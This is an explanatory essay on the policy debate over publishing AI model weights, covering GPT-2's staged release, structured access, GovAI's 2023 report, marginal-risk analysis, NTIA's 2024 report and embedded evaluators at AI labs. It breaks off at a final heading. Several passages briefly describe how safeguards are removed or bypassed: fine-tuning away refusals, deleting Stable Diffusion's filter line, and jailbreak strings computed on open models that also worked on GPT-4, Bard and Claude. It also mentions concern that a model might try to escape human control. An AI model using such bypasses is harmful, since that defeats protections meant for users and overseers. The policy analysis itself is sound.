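# Alternatives to releasing AI model weights: how the debate shifted from 2019 to 2025

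## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the idea of structured access, 2019 to 2022

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters when developers count them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model does its task well, and anyone who has the finished weights and a fairly short piece of code can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them on its own servers. Outside programs usually reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which takes a request and returns the model's output. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether some arrangement short of publishing the weights can provide most of the benefits of publication with fewer of the dangers.

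An API customer sends text to a model and gets text back, on terms that the developer sets and can change. Someone who holds the weights can do things this customer can't, such as run the model unmonitored on private hardware, study its internal workings, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law or remove its refusal to write malware. In a comment to a US government inquiry, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that open weights let academics study a model's internals and let users adapt it to their own ends, but also often let malicious users remove its safeguards.

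Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. A developer that offers the model through an API instead can shut off access the same day if it changes its mind.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The argument took shape on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, announced the language model GPT-2. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a short prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. AI researchers generally shared their trained models at the time, but OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company withheld them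 because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. The company called this an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

There was no timetable yet for the rest. As MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved only in May to what it called staged release: publishing successively larger versions, with time between them to study the effects. It put out the 355-million version that month, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (Its early posts give the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million; they are the same models.)

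In the meantime, OpenAI shared the unreleased versions of GPT-2 with researchers at four institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text once the model had been fine-tuned. In August, OpenAI published the non-commercial legal agreement it had drawn up for sharing the model, so that other organisations could use it.

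OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, who might be motivated by curiosity or ideology. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skill who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and the highest was well-funded professional groups, often working for states. Delaying release would mainly hinder the middle tier, because a state-backed group could train its own model whatever OpenAI did, and the least skilled attackers might struggle to use even a published one.

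In November OpenAI published its findings alongside the full model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what the public already had. That reasoning is fair but limited, because staging makes the conclusion nearly automatic. Even a large increase will look small at each step if it is split into enough steps.

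The Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but detection was a weaker defence than that figure suggests, because most flagged posts can be genuine when machine-written posts are rare. If one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time, then out of 10,000 posts it will flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five flags in six will be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

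OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### The critics, and what the delay could show

Many academics in language processing had disliked the decision from the start. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) summed up their complaint in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*: the model was nothing special, and the secrecy served only to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, disagreed with the first point. He estimated that copying the model would take eighty graphics processors running for a month, at a cost of about $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. Withholding it would therefore give a couple of months' breathing room,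 which he thought worth having. It would not stop a foreign government determined to disrupt an election, which could easily find $100,000, and it would shut out the small organisations that might help build defences. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that OpenAI should release GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones, which he said lose most of their force once the public knows about them. Photoshop did not wreck society, he argued, because everybody learned to doubt photographs. He thought secrecy would hurt a field that had grown fast because researchers could build on one another's models and check one another's claims, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language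 Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison also addresses only part of OpenAI's worry, since public scepticism may make a single forged article less convincing but does little about the volume of spam.

The hardest criticism to answer was that GPT-2 could easily be replicated. OpenAI had admitted in February that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models had also adopted staged release, and OpenAI said that nobody had yet published a full-size model. That same month, two master's students at Brown University did. Gokaslan,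 Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students, who had no earlier experience of language modelling, had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They had adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, so the release of that code had undermined OpenAI's decision to withhold its model. Not everyone found replication easy. Connor Leahy, who also tried to copy GPT-2 that year, conceded in an *Addendum* that his evaluation code was flawed and that he had let training and test data mix.

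The delay gave OpenAI about six months in which nobody published a model of GPT-2's full size, and outside researchers studied the model in that time, before the public had it. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. In November, OpenAI still had no serious misuse to report, although the students' copy had been free to download for more than two months. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth abusing, but this is uncertain because a developer can't see what people do with weights on their own machines. OpenAI could look for little beyond public boasts and public cases.

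### When publication helps the attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that OpenAI and its critics had both relied too heavily on ideas from computer security. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from security researchers, and its critics had borrowed the same researchers' belief that disclosure helps defenders. That belief is often right for software, because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to every computer automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe's counterexample was a gang that had faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The gang exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which can't be fixed with a patch.

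They proposed five factors for judging whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more:

1. Counterfactual possession: how likely each side is to get the knowledge without the publication.
2. Absorption and application capacity: whether each side would notice the work, understand it and have the means to use it.
3. Resources for solution-finding: how many more people would work on a defence after publication.
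4. Availability of effective solutions: whether a good defence exists at all.
5. Difficulty of spreading a solution: whether one company can fix the problem centrally or millions of people must change their ways.

Factors 1 and 2 apply to both attackers and defenders, and the other three only to defenders. GPT-2 illustrates counterfactual possession. A state propaganda agency with its own machine-learning staff could train such a model itself, so publication would help it little. Facebook, as a defender, already employed many AI researchers and would probably have made the relevant discoveries unaided. A small spam business would gain the most from published weights, because it could not pay for the training but could run a downloaded copy. Shevlane and Dafoe placed such actors in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

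They refused to count one common argument for publishing, that somebody else will publish anyway. If every laboratory reasoned that way, all of them would publish, so they argued that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is an attractive rule for a profession, but it can mislead a single laboratory trying to predict the effect of its own decision. OpenAI's restraint achieved much less once the Brown students had released their replication of GPT-2.

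They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count any other benefits of openness, so a publication that harmed security on balance could still be worth making.

### From download to interface

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was far more capable, and this time the company did not release the weights, even in stages. Instead, in June 2020, it opened an API to approved users. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few outsiders could have used the weights anyway, because the models were so large and expensive to run. An API also let the company respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model after releasing the weights. Developers had to pass a review before an application went live, and OpenAI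 said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalisation. It was most wary of open-ended applications that would let people generate large amounts of text on any subject.

OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to keep GPT-3's weights private, so it is hard to say how much safety influenced the decision. In September, it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. But offering the model through an API did let OpenAI observe misuse and act on it. After two years of running the API, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had most feared, which is the kind of thing it had been unable to learn about GPT-2. Later, with Microsoft, it detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As OpenAI pointed out in 2024, if the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without using its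 service. It is harder to know how much losing access hurt the hackers.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' language models above about six billion parameters. OpenAI published no more language-model weights until gpt-oss in 2025.

### Shevlane's structured access

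*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out a theory for a practice that already existed. It started from the observation that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool that writes essays or sorts social media posts. In the debate over GPT-2, people had treated models as information and discussed what to publish and what to hold back. But a developer can also let people use the tool without giving them the information.

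Holding back part of the information works well for facts, as when a hospital shares only part of a medical record. It works badly for knowledge of how to do something because, Shevlane argued, there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not get any output unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane added that a developer cannot take information back and that recipients pass it on. He counted GPT-2's staged release as selective disclosure too. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at fake news, and anyone who had one could modify it.

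Structured access, as he defined it, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software, such as a filter on outputs, or into the developer's procedures, such as vetting customers. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed keyword extraction, banned spam and judged social media applications case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from altering the model or building another like it. Without them, use controls offer little protection, because a user can retrain the model to get around them. The obvious measure is to keep the weights private. Capping queries also helps, because it hinders anyone who wants to train a copy on the model's outputs.

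Shevlane reviewed some attempts to build such controls into downloadable models, including encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, and making the model so sensitive to changes that fine-tuning ruins it. He thought this would be difficult. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor use, ban offenders, tighten the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. Revocable access lets the developer change its decision as the effects become clear.

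Structured access limits researchers, who cannot look inside a model they do not hold. Shevlane suggested that they could send their analysis code to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results, or that trusted scientists could get special logins with deeper access. He acknowledged that it was an open question how much of a model's workings a developer could expose without helping someone steal it. Most of this was still a proposal in 2022, and GovAI's 2023 report developed it further.

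An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that own the models, which have a commercial interest in how they use it. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, or a neutral organisation could host many developers' models and decide who may do what with them. He also argued that releasing the weights does not spread power in the way people assume, because each user can do as they like with the model but has no say over what others do with it. Less powerful people do not always gain the most from a technology that everyone can have. When handcuffs became widely available, he wrote, the power to make arrests did not spread with them, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

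The point about handcuffs is a good argument against the claim that openness equalises power, but it does not show that power is safe with developers. For that, Shevlane relied on outside oversight, which hardly existed. OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit.

### Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stability AI tried a middle course with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers who obtained access and promised a public release soon. This was a gated download, in which approved recipients run the model on their own hardware. The model could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so almost anyone could use a leaked copy.

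Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model on its own servers, according to Solaiman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that 4chan users reportedly obtained the model before its release date and made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Stability AI released the weights to the public on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). The leak therefore came only days before the planned release, and the same fakes would soon have been possible anyway.

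The leak is stronger evidence about gating. OpenAI had begun sharing its largest GPT-2 model with partners in May 2019, and by late August no copy had become public. Stability AI gave access to researchers at large, and its model leaked within two weeks. Solaiman judged gated downloads unreliable because researchers share models with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. She still thought gating made sharing harder.

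## The 2023 case for substitutes for open release

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models, only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, in early March, somebody leaked them, and anyone could get a copy. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected more such leaks because a model's weights usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes and people can share the file without trace.

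In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for public download. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on Llama 2's outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. The licence does little for security, since a person planning a crime will ignore it.

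Downloading a model also saves an attacker the cost of training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while a user could run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour.

### Between closed and open

Solaiman had set out the choices available to Meta in the same study that charted releases since 2018. She arranged these choices along a gradient with six levels of access.

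| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's site or app | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the weights, though other parts may be missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
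| Fully open | Inspect the training data and code as well | BLOOM |

A developer can open most of these levels to everybody or only to people it has approved. Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, and the developer has less control over misuse. The scale is a little too simple, because staged release is more a timetable than a kind of access, and an API can offer anything from text output alone to fairly deep experiments. GovAI's case depended largely on how much an API could offer.

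### GovAI's conditional claim

GovAI published the report by Seger and colleagues in September 2023. They thought that publishing models had so far done more good than harm, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. But they expected that some highly capable models would soon carry extreme risks that outweighed the benefits. They argued that developers should withhold the weights of those models, at least until society had better defences. By "highly capable" they meant models that often match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks, and by extreme risks they meant serious physical harm or disruption to key services, for example from biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

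They were less clear about when such risks would arrive. They advised policymakers to assume that the next generation of models could bring them, but declined in a footnote to predict how risky that generation would be. Their most direct evidence came from Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models. After biosecurity experts had tested Claude, Anthropic reported that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but forecast that it could become real within two or three years.

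Seger and colleagues used Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors to explain why publishing a model might help attackers more than publishing software does. They expected faults in AI models to be much harder to patch than those in software. Developers often cannot tell what inside a model causes a fault, and some faults come from the training data. Nobody can force people who have downloaded a model to install a corrected version.

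Users may also have reasons to refuse the correction. A software patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety patch for a model often removes a capability. Fraudsters and people who make nude art with an image generator both have a reason to keep the old version.

Removing safeguards can be very easy. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code, because the filter was added to the program that ran the model. For later versions, Stability AI instead removed inappropriate images from the training data so that the model would not learn to make them. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, although giving a model new dangerous abilities takes a suitable dataset and more skill.

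Published weights can endanger closed models. In 2023 researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues counted this against publication, but it also supports the case for publication, because researchers used open weights to find a weakness that the closed models already had.

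They called their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative because the balance would vary with the model, its uses and the parts released. The case for withholding weights therefore also depended on whether other arrangements could provide the benefits of openness. They considered three: outside evaluation, faster progress and more widely shared control over AI.

### Outside evaluation

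Anyone can test an open-weight model, and many testers will notice faults that the developer's staff miss. Some of those faults appear only after fine-tuning, so testers who can only send requests to the model will never see them.

Seger and colleagues proposed that developers give deeper access to trusted auditors and to red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an early example, OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before release, largely by prompting it. For tests that needed fine-tuning, a developer could offer a suitable API or a gated download, though a gated download could leak, as LLaMA's had.

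Another substitute proposed in 2023 was staged release, as with GPT-2, but with each larger version available only through an API, so that the developer could add safeguards before offering the next one. If the developer has to add many, that is a good reason never to publish the weights, because users could remove the safeguards. Staged release delays access for everyone who would benefit from the model, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

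Bounties would bring in testers whom developers had not thought to invite. OpenAI had tried one with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in API credits for reports of safety failures. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but they seemed to contain few problems that its own testers had missed. Those testers may have done well, or outsiders may be able to find only so much through a chat interface. Seger and colleagues thought it was unclear how much API access limited outside testers.

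Their main worry was who would choose the auditors. A developer could pick a "friendly" one who shared its views or depended on its money, and who might overlook embarrassing failures. They suggested that governments make audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models, and that auditors publish their reports or give them to a government overseer. Developers could not be relied on to adopt either measure on their own.

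### Progress, and how deep research access must go

Seger and colleagues divided progress into new applications, safety research and more capable models. They thought open weights helped most with applications, because a small company could adapt a finished model to its own product and test the result thoroughly. They proposed plugins and gated downloads as substitutes. Plugins connect a model to another service, and the developer or an auditor could review them first. Gated downloads would be open only to companies that pass an identity check. The developer would record each recipient's purpose and funding, and could put a unique fingerprint in each copy of the weights to help trace leaks. Plugins replace little of what open weights offer, because they let a model book a flight or search a database but do not change the model.

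They expected open release to matter less for more capable models. Training a leading model already cost $10 million to $100 million in computing. They expected that cost to reach billions and thought a few rich laboratories would make nearly all advances at the frontier. They also doubted that faster progress of this kind was a benefit if it outran safety.

The access a safety researcher needs depends on the question. An ordinary API is often enough to measure how frequently a model gives false answers. Studying how training changes a model's behaviour requires fine-tuning it, and ordinary APIs may limit the amount or content of the training data. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, requires reading and altering the model's internal values. Seger and colleagues accepted that this needs full or nearly full access, but thought withholding that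 access was a small loss at the time because the methods could not yet handle the largest models. That argument would weaken as the methods improved.

Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed a research API as a partial substitute for open release. It would give approved researchers, red teams and auditors more freedom to fine-tune models than customers get, with permissions matched to their projects. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, where the developer could check the fine-tuning data for signs of misuse. For some academics, this could be more useful than downloading the weights, because universities often lack the hardware to run the largest models.

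Researchers also need to know what they are testing. One team wanted to measure the effect of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, but had to leave out the comparison with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version, because they could not tell whether the two models differed in other ways or had even started from the same base model. OpenAI could have told them without releasing any weights.

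In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued more broadly that auditors need to do more than query a model. Auditors who can also see its weights and internal activity can attack it more effectively, interpret it and fine-tune it. Documents about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model help them further. A good research API could supply much of this access, though each addition gives the developer more to protect.

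Even a generous research API leaves the developer in charge of what people study. Seger and colleagues used the phrase "independence by permissions" for research that is honest and competent but limited to what the developer allows. Scientists may not know what access to request, because only the developer knows, or suspects, where the interesting problems are. If there are too many applicants, the developer may favour friends or people whose work helps it sell the product. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body decide who gets access and how much, and named Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce as a possible host.

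### Control over AI

Many supporters of open release care most about who holds power over AI. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing Stable Diffusion by saying he trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues replied that "democratising AI" can mean four things: letting more people build AI, use it, profit from it or decide how society governs it. Publishing weights helps most with building and least with governing. It can even strengthen the original developer, which can absorb outsiders' improvements into its products and hire people who already know its tools.

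On governance, they proposed that companies and governments consult the public through online platforms or citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. A laboratory could also change its own structure, for example by giving a randomly selected public committee control of a "golden share" that outvotes all the others. Governments could require authorisation before the release of a large model.

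These measures and open weights address different problems. A citizens' assembly may give a Kenyan software company a small say in what an American laboratory permits, but Llama 2 lets that company build its product without asking. Seger and colleagues admitted that their substitutes for driving progress would not necessarily make up for everything lost by withholding weights, and that limitation applies even more to these measures. Most of the measures also needed a law or a company willing to give up power.

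### The case for openness

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness in late October 2023. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that it was naive at best to think only tight corporate control could prevent large-scale harm. They also wanted lower barriers for new companies, since hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few hands.

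Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (December 2023) raised more detailed objections. It examined how much risk open weights add beyond what closed models and search engines already allow, and found little evidence for most of the proposed dangers. The evidence was better for sexual images of children and fake sexual images made without consent. But the image models used to make these need far less computing to train than the leading language models, so a licensing scheme aimed at expensive models would not cover them.

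Stanford HAI also pointed out that rules that seem neutral can burden open developers much more than others. If developers are liable for whatever people produce with their models, a developer that has published its weights takes on a risk it cannot control. GovAI had suggested that governments consider liability and licensing, among other measures.

GovAI could reply that its claim concerned future models, so weak evidence of harm from Llama 2 did not refute it. Because nobody can recall published weights, a government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late. This is a good argument for testing a model before release, as GovAI recommended, but a weaker one for withholding it, since a developer could say the same of every new model without ever having to produce evidence. Seger and colleagues recognised that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

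The two sides held similar views on the models of 2023. They disagreed about who should have to prove their case and whether anyone would build the substitutes.

### Evaluators inside the companies, 2026

Three years later, outside auditors had much deeper access to the leading laboratories than the GPT-4 testers had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model come too late, because serious failures can occur while a company is still training it or using it internally. Publishing the weights would not solve this problem either, because it lets people examine the finished model but not the decisions, monitoring and incidents that came before it.

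In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions. METR had begun one review under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

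METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

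OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, and said this was not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions and does not let Transluce publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and can publicly disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

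Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that few could talk freely to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors.

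GovAI's worry about friendly auditors still applies, since the companies choose the auditors and set the terms of their access. The right to disclose redactions and refusals helps readers know when something is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion for themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" were justified yet, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. On that view, many people need to examine the same evidence while the science is this young, and a confidential audit doesn't allow that.

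The new arrangements do little for ordinary researchers. A doctoral student who wants to fine-tune a leading closed model or examine its internal activity does not benefit directly from METR's desks at Anthropic and would still need a research API or an open-weight model. Transluce itself said that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and that it would support efforts to widen access for other researchers.

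## The US decision of 2024 not to restrict open weights

At the end of 2023, supporters and critics of open release still disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. In 2024 they came closer to agreeing that the case should rest on marginal risk, which is how much harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and older software. Showing that somebody could misuse an open model does little to settle whether it should be released, because people can misuse almost any capable model.

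*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but critics of open release can use the procedure too.

### Six steps, and one example

The procedure comes from computer security, where engineers list who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps. One example from Kapoor and colleagues was attackers using a model to find security flaws in software.

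1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. They also need only one working flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders for reporting bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
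4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using an open model this way. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 some code with a known flaw, both models found it. A closed model's developer can monitor such requests but may not be able to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work.
5. Judge how easily defenders can respond. Language models had already improved one popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
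6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not upset the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. A single Telegram bot had already made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques, but once somebody had fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, anyone could run it on a laptop without skill. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading. They recommended targeting the fine-tuned versions and the sites that distributed the images.

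They also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four of the six did not show any marginal risk. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs more than the writing. A study of pandemic viruses did not compare a model's help with what people could find online. GovAI's 2023 report, which they scored only on cyberattacks, warned about malware without identifying the attackers or checking whether a closed model would help them as much. Only a study of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse covered every step.

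Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. GovAI's main claim could not have passed the fourth step in any case, because it was about future models. The procedure also does not weigh risks against benefits and, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, leaves out dangers that nobody has foreseen.

If the baseline for judging each new model were only the open models already available, every release would look like a small step. OpenAI's reasoning about the last stage of GPT-2's release had the same weakness.

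### The government's question

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI requiring the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The report was to cover "dual-use foundation models", general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. In February 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was responsible for the work, published a request for comment that cited GovAI's report. It received 332 responses.

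The responses ranged widely. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Databricks, a software company, wanted developers to be free to publish even the most advanced models. Commenters on both sides generally accepted marginal risk as the right test.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) defined that test strictly. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology and smaller models, and from weights already published. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

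It found too little evidence to say whether open weights did more harm than good overall. It also found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, and it called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear.

NTIA then weighed three options:

- **Restrict open weights.** This could make it harder for criminals and rival states to build on American models. It could also slow safety research and push talent abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing.
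- **Monitor the models and prepare to act.** This would keep the benefits of openness while the government learned more, but it would cost money and place reporting duties on companies.
- **Accept or promote openness.** This would burden developers least, but would leave the government less able to see a danger coming.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crossed one. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks of open weights or respond to them effectively.

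### Structured access in reserve

In its report, NTIA treated structured access and staged release mainly as forms of restriction. Under the first option, the government could decide who may run a model, fine-tune it or build products on it, or could require developers to widen access in stages. NTIA thought such measures would burden open developers heavily and should require significant evidence of risk. It was more favorable to structured access for researchers, which it suggested for models whose dangers were still poorly understood. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models.

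GovAI had recommended these arrangements as substitutes to put in place before a dangerous model arrived. NTIA mostly kept them in reserve.

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how thresholds might work, based on the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. Officials would track how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If it takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting the models or the materials. If the average person could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the only remedy in the example would be to restrict the models. NTIA did not present these thresholds as policy.

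NTIA also wanted early warnings, which it called leading indicators. The most important was the capabilities of closed models, since open models would probably match them within months or years. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" because restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model.

Despite their different recommendations, NTIA and GovAI both accepted the open models that already existed, wanted outside audits and thought some future models might be too dangerous to publish. They disagreed about what to do when the evidence was unclear. GovAI wanted developers to hold back highly capable models until society had better defences, whereas NTIA wanted publication to continue until the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

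This is a disagreement about the burden of proof. NTIA recognised that waiting for evidence could mean getting it only after a dangerous model had been released. Watching closed models is a sensible answer as long as open models reach dangerous capabilities later and the government can act in the interval.

### Llama 3.1, Carnegie and SB 1047

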